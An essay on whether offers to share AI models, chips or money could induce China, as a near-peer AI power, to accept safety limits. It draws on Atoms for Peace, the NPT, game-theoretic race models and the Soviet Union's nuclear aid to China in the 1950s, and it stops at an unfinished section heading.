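# Whether benefit-sharing offers appeal to China as a near-peer AI power

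## What is a benefit-sharing offer, and for whom was it designed?

In AI policy, benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI resources, AI systems or the income from AI. Some people favour it as development aid. Governments can also use it to persuade a state to accept an obligation it would otherwise refuse. In the usual design, the United States and its allies provide model access, computing power or money, and recipients agree in return to follow safety rules for advanced AI.

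The design of benefit-sharing offers goes back to the nuclear diplomacy of the 1950s and 1960s, when a few governments had a dangerous technology and many others wanted its peaceful uses. China fits this design badly because it has many AI developers of its own, and an offer that would attract a country with none may not appeal to it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use the term "frontier AI states" for countries whose companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models. As of January 2025, they put the United States and China at the head of that group.

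A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers need enormous computing power, or compute, to train one, and more to run it. Most of that compute comes from specialised chips that very few firms know how to make. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. This concentration lets governments restrict other countries' access to compute. Since October 2022, US export controls have required sellers to get a government licence to ship advanced chips to certain destinations, above all China. Japan and the Netherlands cooperate by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

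A near-peer is a country close enough to the leader in a technology to build most of what the leader could offer it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and adds that signatories' incentives may be sensitive to that gap. The assumption covers only models, and the gap in chips or data centres could be quite different. If it is roughly right and Chinese developers keep pace, an offer of today's best American model would give China something it would otherwise build itself in well under a year.

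### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a plan for nuclear cooperation to the United Nations General Assembly. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, started by admitting that America had lost its nuclear monopoly. The United States had conducted 42 test explosions since July 1945, but Britain and Canada also knew how to make the bomb, and the Soviet Union had exploded a series of devices, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions. He expected the knowledge to reach other countries, possibly all of them.

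Eisenhower proposed a kind of bank for nuclear material, run by a new international agency under the United Nations. The governments "principally involved" would jointly contribute uranium and fissionable material (the material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles. The agency would store and guard the material, and its experts would use it for agriculture, medicine and above all electricity generation in what he called the "power-starved areas of the world". The US Department of Energy (DOE), in its *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), likewise summarises the plan as the nuclear nations handing over material and the agency sharing it with other nations.

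Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to be a contributor, saying that of the powers principally involved it "must, of course, be one". This makes it the closest early precedent for China's position in AI, because it was a rival that had already mastered the technology. Moscow could produce its own reactors and fuel, and Eisenhower did not try to win it over with them. He listed other gains from such a plan: the world's atomic stockpiles would begin to lose destructive power, the great powers of East and West would show that they cared about more than armaments, and a new channel for talks would open. He also made the plan easy to join. The first contributions would be small, and it could begin without a worldwide inspection system, since any attempt to set one up would bring "irritations and mutual suspicions".

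Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed supplying electricity to power-starved areas without asking them for anything in return, such as a promise to forgo weapons or consent to inspection. People now cite the speech as the model for trading access for restraint, but governments added those conditions later, first through the International Atomic Energy Agency and then through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

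The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was created in 1957. The IAEA speech *Ceremony for Dedication of Bust of Eisenhower* describes the agency's creation as a practical manifestation of Eisenhower's vision. The exchange took its lasting form in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party makes two large concessions. It promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. It also accepts IAEA safeguards under Article III on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the agency can verify that none is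 diverted to weapons.

In exchange, a non-nuclear-weapon state receives benefits set out mainly in Article IV. It has a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help are to do so, especially in the territories of non-nuclear-weapon states, taking into account the needs of developing areas. Article V also promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded research and development costs.

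The nuclear-weapon states gave up far less. They promised not to pass weapons on or help others build them and, like every other party, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Article III does not oblige them to accept safeguards. China exploded its first device in 1964, so the cut-off date put it in the same class as the United States and the Soviet Union. The NPT would not have required Beijing to renounce the bomb in exchange for reactors, because the treaty's main inducement was meant for states that did not have the weapon.

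The Soviet Union also helped to make the offer of civil nuclear aid in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which could not enter into force until Moscow, London and Washington had all ratified it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become mutually vulnerable and found that both gained from limiting further proliferation. If he is right, the two rivals jointly offered civil nuclear aid to third countries, and that aid explains little about why the rivals themselves agreed to the treaty. Boudreaux doubts that a multilateral agreement on AI will have a similar basis until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

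Scholars disagree about how well the aid worked even on the countries it was meant for. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly when they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because such programmes draw attention and raise the cost of sanctions. The findings probably differ partly because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation agreements, while Miller counted power programmes. The standard cautionary example is India, whose 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Designers of AI offers have had to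 account for the possibility that a recipient will take the benefit and still keep the option of doing what the offer was meant to prevent.

### The AI versions

The most direct descendant of Eisenhower's speech is *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who had earlier worked at OpenAI. It asks member states for three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the loss of control over autonomous systems. They would share the benefits of safe frontier systems, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. And they would use export controls and other tools together to stop non-members from building or obtaining high-risk systems and undercutting everyone else.

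The parts depend on one another. Regulation makes it harder for a government to attract AI companies, so benefit sharing compensates governments that regulate. Non-proliferation protects these members against a reckless outsider. The whole arrangement relies on the threat of exclusion, since a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thought this threat was credible in 2024 because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips.

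The possible benefits he lists are subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training and other domestic capacity-building, and cash. He has mainly countries of the Global South in mind as recipients, and he wants them to take the lead in saying which benefits they would find attractive. He also concludes from the nuclear case that if a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips or the model weights (the trained parameters that let anyone run a model), the benefits would undermine the purpose of the scheme.

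*Chips for Peace* presents China as a competing donor, whose technological aid comes with fewer conditions, and as a possible threat to the scheme, but not as a recipient. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build a chip industry independent of the controls, and writes that if it succeeds, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined. He leaves open whether a scheme led by democracies should admit China. He does not say what would make China want to join, and his list of benefits gives little indication.

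Other proposals rely more on exclusion than on offering benefits. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, for compliance with international oversight standards. Certified states could then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips and similar inputs to them. The import rule is relevant to a near-peer because it does not depend on the other side lacking AI, and a country with a strong AI industry has more exports to lose. But a government that resents being penalised in this way may retaliate instead of signing.

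*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an international AI agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which participants would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced chips. The paper treats the US export controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of such a regime. The incentive to join is therefore access to chips that the members themselves have withheld. That access is worth a good deal to a state that cannot make such chips, but its value falls as the state learns to make them.

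All of these schemes rely on a comparison between chips and nuclear material, which O'Keefe himself calls imperfect because AI has far more harmless and useful applications than highly enriched uranium. In July 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded to a related comparison in its editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026). A New York Times commentary had argued that Washington sees cutting-edge AI as a kind of nuclear weapon, while Beijing treats it more like nuclear energy, a lower-risk technology to share and sell. The editorial found the analogy imprecise but broadly fair. One editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. But if they do see AI that way, they would regard access to an American model as a commercial product and find it strange to accept inspections in exchange.

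### What could a government share?

Dennis and colleagues give the fullest list of what a state could offer, organized by stage of AI production. They treat the motives for benefit sharing separately: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that share.

The chain starts with the resources for developing AI: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. Governments could pool compute in a common facility, as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise compute for selected developers. The form of sharing affects bargaining because a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access at any time, but chips stay with the recipient once delivered.

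A donor can also offer access to finished systems. People can use a model through an application, or build on it through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model while the developer keeps the model itself. They can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it without anyone's permission. The donor then has no way to enforce conditions.

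The remaining option is to share financial proceeds. Companies could promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and enlarge their aid budgets, or set up an international fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Money has the advantage that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

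The needs in the report are mostly those of poor countries. Only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a year of ChatGPT Plus at 20 dollars a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Neither figure describes any difficulty China may have with AI. Dennis and colleagues write that AI development takes place largely in "a few high-income countries and China", and that the United States and China control far more compute than any other country. In discussing the geopolitical motives, they describe China as a giver, for instance through its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which promises AI infrastructure and services to poorer countries.

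The report briefly considers sharing benefits with rivals. If the United States used its lead and its hold on the supply chain to become extremely dominant, it might offer competitor states restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The report adds that any such programme would pose "greater political and security challenges" than sharing with other countries. A China that needed this reassurance would have fallen far behind and would no longer be a near-peer. The report has no worked-out offer for a situation in which the two countries are months apart.

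Dennis and colleagues set out five general challenges for benefit sharing, and their importance changes when the recipient is China. The first is redundancy, meaning that the benefits may spread through markets without any programme as prices fall and capable open models circulate freely. For access to models, this is already close to true in China, whose own companies build frontier models, while for most countries it is a possibility to watch. It is less clear for compute, since the export controls exist to stop the market from supplying it.

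The second challenge is that sharing may be intractable, because governments and companies would have to make sacrifices for foreigners, and recipients would have no court in which to enforce the promise. Dennis and colleagues point to the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income for foreign aid, which only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023. If donors break a promise of that size to poor countries, Chinese officials have reason to doubt a larger one from a rival.

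Sharing may also increase risk, according to the report, which draws on formal models of technological races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In some of these models, a state far behind the leader may decide that racing is pointless, but a gift of technology can tempt it to enter by narrowing the gap and improving its chance of winning. China is already competing, so the possibility that a gift would help it win matters more than the temptation to enter. American officials would therefore ask how much any proposed benefit would shorten the seven-month gap.

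The fourth challenge is that leading states are reluctant to share what they regard as strategically valuable. Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most. A study by Ding (2024), described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, offers some historical support. It examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The countries could share information about simple safety technologies fairly easily. Sharing more complex ones required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information about its own systems.

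Coercion is the last of the five. A powerful state could impose new trade controls and then offer to ease them in exchange for an agreement that mainly preserves its own lead. Or it could let a country grow dependent on its AI systems and later threaten to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues worry about this on behalf of low- and middle-income countries, and they cite the NPT as a case where restrictions that improved global security also produced lasting, resented inequality. A government with the means to refuse is harder to coerce and better placed to notice the attempt. An offer to relax controls aimed specifically at China would invite suspicion of coercion.

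### Benefits and power

All the offers so far leave the giver roughly as far ahead as before. A transfer large enough to change the balance between giver and receiver is called power sharing. Access to a generation-old American model through an API that the provider monitors and can switch off is benefit sharing, but unrestricted access to the best models, possession of their weights, or a veto over their use would be power sharing. A binding vote on whether to deploy a new system would also be power sharing, while an invitation to an ethics working group would not, because it changes little. The line is blurry, and even money can count as power sharing if the sums are very large and the donor cannot take them back.

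The distinction matters if the United States one day decides that China must stop developing extremely advanced AI. There is strong reason to doubt that benefits would be enough to persuade China. It would be giving up its own route to a technology that might decide both countries' economic and military standing, while the United States kept developing it. If the United States later broke its promise to share the benefits, it would have the technology and China would have little to show for stopping. Ordinary ways of making a promise credible, such as treaties, inspections or penalties agreed in advance, work only while the stronger party has something to fear from breaking it. A large enough lead in AI might remove that fear. Chinese leaders who expected this could reject a deal that would leave them better off if both sides kept it.

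Power sharing would address part of the worry, because China would hold something that Washington could not simply withdraw. But it is very close to what the export controls are meant to prevent. A state that expects a reward for slowing down also has a reason to speed up first, so that it has more to bargain with.

A country needs less in return for a smaller concession, and a commitment to test models before release is a much smaller concession than a halt. But some of the difficulty remains even for small concessions, because the features that make a benefit safe for the United States to give (an older model, close monitoring, a right to withdraw it) also reduce its value to a country with capable developers of its own.

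## When would a benefit change the decision of a country that can build its own AI?

The same offer can attract one government and leave another indifferent, and a simple formula helps to show why. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on real negotiations. Suppose a state accepts a safety commitment in exchange for a benefit only if G is larger than C, where

G = p(1 − s)V − (1 − p)D

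V is the value of the benefit to the state, and s is the share of that value it could get without the deal, by building the same thing or buying it elsewhere. The giver keeps its word with probability p. If the giver breaks its word, the state loses something it has come to rely on and suffers damage D. C is the cost of the commitment. The first half of the formula is the extra value the state expects, and the second half is the harm it expects from a broken promise.

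Here are two states that receive an identical offer.

| | Developing state | Near-peer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benefit (V) | 10 | 10 |
| Share available without the deal (s) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance the giver keeps its word (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Damage if the giver withdraws it (D) | 2 | 6 |
| Expected gain (G) | 6.8 | −2 |
| Cost of the commitment (C) | 1 | 5 |
| Decision | accepts | refuses |

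The developing state expects 7.2 from the benefit and subtracts 0.4 for the risk of withdrawal. The near-peer expects only 1, because it could get most of the value anyway and half doubts the promise. It then subtracts 3 for that risk. Its G is below zero, so it would turn the offer down even if the commitment required no sacrifice.

A perfectly reliable promise (p = 1) would raise the near-peer's G to 2, still less than the 5 needed to persuade it. If the benefit were as scarce for the near-peer as for the developing state (s = 0.1) but trust stayed at 0.5, G would be 1.5. The offer would persuade the near-peer only if both changes were made, which would give a G of 9.

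The formula is crude in at least two ways that matter for China. It assumes the state bears C in full even if the giver cheats, but a real government might be able to withdraw its commitment and recover part of C. C is also a net cost, so if Chinese officials wanted a safety rule for their own reasons, C could be close to zero or even negative, and they would need no inducement to adopt the rule.

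### What each offer changes

The main problem with offering China access to an American model is that Chinese developers can supply much of what it would provide. If the access is through an API, China would also become more dependent on it over time, as companies build products on it. Open weights would remove that danger, but China could download them without a deal.

Chips are a stronger offer because export controls keep s lower than it would be in an open market. A buyer also keeps the chips it has received, so D is smaller than for cloud computing. Lifting the controls would have a similar value but a lower p, since a government can usually reimpose a restriction it has lifted. In both cases, s rises as Chinese manufacturers improve.

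As a benefit, money is almost the opposite of model access. A state cannot easily get the same payment elsewhere, and a payment already made creates little dependence, but its value, V, would have to be enormous to matter to an economy of China's size. A seat in an international body is also hard to get elsewhere (low s), because only the existing members can grant it, but its value depends on whether the body decides anything. Joint safety research mainly lowers C, by making it easier to comply with a safety rule.

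For any of these offers, the giver must decide whether to keep the right to withdraw the benefit. That right gives the recipient a reason to keep its commitment, but it lowers p and raises D. Irrevocable delivery reassures the recipient but removes that reason. Governments can limit how much either side could lose at once by dividing the exchange into small steps, with each side waiting for the other to act before giving more.

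Small steps don't help if the United States gains a lead so large that it could ignore its promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible solution. Before either country knows who will win, the United States and China could agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. But the winner would have no incentive to keep the agreement once it had won, so the two countries would need a way to bind themselves beforehand.

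*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts older models of military signalling to the same problem. In the paper, the leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, because a rival that feared this might attack first. Two of the possible signals are tying hands, where a state arranges to face a penalty later if it breaks its word, and sunk costs, where a state gives something up immediately to show that it is serious. Tying hands would do little to reassure China if a decisive advantage let the leading state ignore the penalty.

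### Why a large enough benefit may be too large to give

So far only the recipient has had to say yes. Between rivals the giver has its own objection, which scholars of international relations discuss under the name of relative gains: a state cares about how a deal changes its position against the other side, as well as about what it receives. Suppose each unit that the rival gains costs the giver k, and the rival's commitment is worth M to the giver. The giver then loses kG, which must be less than M, so a deal needs

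C < G < M/k

For example, a commitment might leave the near-peer worse off by 5 and the giver better off by 8. If k is 0.5, the upper limit is 16, so any benefit whose net gain to the near-peer is between 5 and 16 would satisfy both. If k is 2, the upper limit falls to 4, which is less than the 5 the near-peer needs, so no benefit would satisfy both. With these values, no deal is possible once k reaches 1.6.

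Even the hopeful case could easily fail, because the recipient discounts a promise it distrusts, while a giver that keeps its word bears the full loss. If the giver relied only on a more generous offer, it would have to raise V above 80 to lift the near-peer in the table above its threshold of 5. Keeping its word would then mean handing over a real gain of more than 16 (a fifth of 80). At k = 0.5, the giver would lose more than 8, which is the entire value of the commitment. China's distrust can therefore make a deal a net loss for the United States.

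The value of k depends on the benefit. The United States would lose almost nothing by giving Chinese farmers a better crop forecast, but it might lose a great deal by sending China a large shipment of the chips that train frontier models. A rival is likely to put the highest value on benefits that would help it compete, but those also have a high k, and beyond some size they become power sharing.

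Sometimes k is negative, and the giver gains when its rival does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leader may share a technology unilaterally when this serves its own interests. A method for preventing accidents could be an example. Such technologies are worth sharing, but they make poor inducements because the rival can see that the giver would want it to have them even without a deal.

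### Can a leader persuade a laggard to stop racing?

The formula covers a single decision, but two countries in a race respond to each other for years. Stafford and Trager (*The IAEA Solution*, 2022) ask when the leader in such a race can persuade the country behind it, the laggard, to stop competing in return for some of the leader's discoveries. The paper is a preliminary draft that relies on mathematics and numerical computation and uses no data on real AI programmes.

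In each period of the model, both states choose whether to pay for research, which yields a discovery with a fixed probability. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady income that the states split once both have the knowledge. At some unknown point, a discovery is "transformative AI", which ends the race. The first state to reach it receives a reward in every later period, and the other state suffers a loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

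Under the proposed bargain, the laggard gives up research. Each time the leader discovers something, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes permanently. The leader gets a certain victory, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

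When ordinary AI brings in little income, the bargain works best if the laggard is far behind, since a distant laggard will take the deal or drop out. But if ordinary AI is moderately profitable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is exactly two. If losing is less harmful in the same example, no gap works, because the leader has less to fear from a race. And if ordinary AI is profitable enough, the two states race whatever the gap.

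Stafford and Trager also compare sharing technology with paying money. A laggard that receives regular payments instead of knowledge falls further behind each year. Once it can no longer threaten to race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will resume research before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and neither side signs a deal. A lump sum fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. For some values in the model, though, only payments work.

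A footnote in the draft mentions API access as another way to compensate a laggard. Like money, API access would let the gap grow, because the laggard would use the technology without learning how to make it. If the American government offered China API access for its own safety, the offer would therefore do little to preserve China's bargaining position.

A bargain can be possible without perfect monitoring for some parameter values, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off. This holds in one extension of the model where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and in another where the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

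This model is hard to apply to China. As the laggard, China would have to abandon the most powerful technology and accept that its rival will have it first, which makes C very large. China also has AI companies with products to sell, so it may fall in the range where ordinary AI is too profitable for any bargain to work. The model has a single gap in knowledge, while China could be close behind in AI models and much further behind in chips. In the model, a laggard that stops research learns only what the leader chooses to share, but Chinese developers can also learn from published papers and open-weight models. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into the model's units. If the gap is small in those units, the laggard is the one that refuses the bargain.

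The historical evidence in the draft supports the same conclusion. Stafford and Trager interpret the NPT as a Goldilocks case: the superpowers conceded civil nuclear aid because several countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close. They acknowledge that Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was such a trade. Even if they are right, the trade was not meant for China, because China already had the bomb.

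### Does helping a laggard make the race more dangerous?

Even if China accepted a benefit, the United States would have to consider how the race would unfold afterwards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines two states deciding when to deploy a risky military technology. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike. In the paper, "enmity" means how much a state minds losing to its rival.

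In this work, whether narrowing the gap through sharing raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the level of enmity and the laggard's capability. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too crude to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits. Helping it catch up then increases the risk, because it now has something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it is already cutting corners to try to win from behind. Helping it catch up then reduces the risk, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

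If China lags at all, it is a capable laggard, so whether letting it catch up would improve safety depends largely on enmity, which nobody has measured on the model's scale. An American official would have a safety argument for letting China catch up if they believed the rivalry was bitter, and an argument against it if they believed the rivalry was moderate. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results too generally. They suggest that reducing enmity, or dissuading both sides from deploying the riskiest technology, may be more effective than adjusting the capability gap.

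They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back from the most powerful version when each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If research reduces that risk to just under 17 percent, both deploy that version at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Larger improvements do reduce the danger. The example suggests that sharing safety knowledge with a rival is not always harmless.

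These results hold only if leaders in both Beijing and Washington consider a shared disaster worse than losing. The model also doesn't include sharing as a choice. It compares a race in which one side leads with a tied race, so readers have to infer what a transfer would do.

Each state in the model also knows exactly how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. A benefit that came with inspections could have this last effect on the United States and China by showing them that they are close.

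### Limits instead of benefits

Sharing benefits may be the wrong basis for an agreement between rivals. When rival powers have agreed on a dangerous technology that both possess, they have usually done so by accepting limits in exchange for limits. Under the START I treaty of 1991, as Stafford and Trager recount, the United States and the Soviet Union each reduced their deployed nuclear warheads to about 6,000. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives this agreement as an example of collective action to reduce risk. Neither agreement depended on one side supplying the other with technology.

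A reciprocal limit looks much better in the formula than model access. The benefit to China is American restraint, which China cannot produce itself, so s is zero. D is the time China would lose if the United States cheated, and it stays small as long as China finds out quickly and can resume its own work.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how restraint can arise without payments. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and if they get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels they may either race or slow down together, and at high levels racing is no longer a stable outcome. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United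 States and China. But a government may care about things other than profit, and it will slow down to avoid a disaster only if it believes in the danger.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. In the main example, with illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. This gain of 1.5 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and savings on development, and it limits what each country will pay for monitoring. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret development to overtake a leader that had paused. That time shrinks as both countries install more computing power, and after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

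China's closeness to the leader is a difficulty here too. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and in Gan's example that makes the pause unsustainable from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, though he cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country's security.

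Current proposals for a US–China agreement mostly rely on reciprocal limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the two governments lead a coalition and sit together on its governing council. Both would make independent efforts to verify that neither is advancing towards superintelligence, so the benefit to each is assurance that the other is keeping to the limits.

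Benefits might still be useful when an agreement limits one country more than the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. The resulting agreement mostly restricts the United States, but it might also give China the previous generation of models or a share of American economic growth. The United States negotiates because of the threat of war, and the benefits are a possible extra. Under a more even agreement, a freeze would keep the trailing country in second place while it lasted, and China might reasonably ask for something in return.

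## What did China learn from the Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid in 1959–60?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build a nuclear industry and promised it a model of an atomic bomb. It broke the promise in 1959 and recalled its experts the following year, but China still tested a bomb in October 1964. This history is good evidence that China cannot rely on foreign suppliers. It is much weaker evidence for the other conclusion people usually draw, that China does not need them, because China had already done much of the work with Soviet help before that help ended.

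### What Moscow promised, and why

Mao Zedong already wanted a Chinese bomb before Moscow offered any help with one. The Soviet Union was willing to protect China with its own nuclear weapons (a "nuclear umbrella"), but Moscow would have decided whether to use them. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews, reports that Mao's visit to Moscow in early 1950, when Stalin showed him a film of a Soviet nuclear test, strengthened his resolve to develop an independent capability. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, the United States threatened China with nuclear attack. In April 1956, according to the National Security Archive, Mao told the Politburo that China had to have the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied".

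When Mao asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help in October 1954, Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on economic development, but offered a small research reactor. Agreements over the next two years added a cyclotron (a particle accelerator for nuclear research), uranium prospecting and training for Chinese physicists. Officially, all of it was for peaceful purposes, but on 15 January 1955, two days before Moscow announced the aid, Chinese leaders secretly approved a weapons programme. Mao was already allowing for the loss of Soviet help, more than four years before it happened. He told them that with Soviet assistance they had to succeed, and added: "We can also achieve success even if we do it ourselves."

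Military help came more slowly. When China asked for comprehensive help with missiles in 1956, Moscow offered little more than teaching materials, instructors and places for 50 students. Nie Rongzhen, who led the missile effort, was very disappointed. He told his colleagues that they would go ahead "with or without the Soviet aid", and kept negotiating for more.

Soviet politics then led Moscow to offer more. In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly declared his support. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in China told Nie that Moscow was willing to help with new weapons. The two governments signed a defence technology accord on 15 October, in which the Soviet Union agreed to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. It also agreed to sell China the equipment to enrich uranium for weapons and supply the uranium compound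 needed to start the enrichment plant. In addition, it would send sample missiles, help China produce them, and help design a nuclear test site.

The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes the pledge of a prototype warhead as part of the accord "at least in Mao's understanding". Khrushchev seems to have understood it much the same way. In April 1958 he wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai that his government had chosen an agency to handle the prototype and would finish the work quickly.

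In return, Khrushchev got political support, and China also endorsed Soviet positions on arms control. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* says China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pursuing its own weapons. The inducement worked, but only for commitments that required little of China. The chief Soviet adviser, Ivan Arkhipov, recalled that when Moscow asked China in 1958 to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons, it got no reply. When Moscow asked about proliferation the next year, the Chinese answered that they expected it "to carry out the agreements" and deliver the equipment. The proposed ban would have defeated the purpose of the aid, so China's refusal is hardly surprising.

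### What arrived

By 1958 the two countries had signed six nuclear agreements, which covered almost every step from uranium mining to a test explosion. China paid for at least part of this help. For example, it paid 20 percent of the costs of a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and reimbursed the Soviet Union for early missile assistance.

Counts of the Soviet experts vary widely. A former vice minister of the ministry that ran China's nuclear industry remembered more than 1,000 working there, while Russian sources give 640 for the nuclear programme. By a narrower count, 233 experts helped with the initial design and construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. About 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design. Shen and Xia also report that China's Institute of Physics grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 in two and a half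 years under a Soviet team, though the 6,000 probably includes many other staff.

In December 1957 two trains brought China 60 railway cars of R-2 missiles and related equipment. The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. Qian Xuesen, the head of China's missile academy, told the soldiers that it was not advanced but "enables us to avoid detours". A group of 103 Soviet specialists started the training, and 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to use such missiles by the following July.

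Moscow restricted what its experts could teach about the bomb. They could discuss only the parts of a 1951 design that they were responsible for, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The historians Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng found that China got advanced technology for its research reactor but not for the diffusion barrier, a component it needed to enrich uranium. Nie thought the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment so that the Soviet Union could stay well ahead.

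In the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, a laggard gives up its own research in exchange for older technology. China never gave up its nuclear research, and it used each Soviet transfer to get closer to building its own bomb.

### The refusal and the recall

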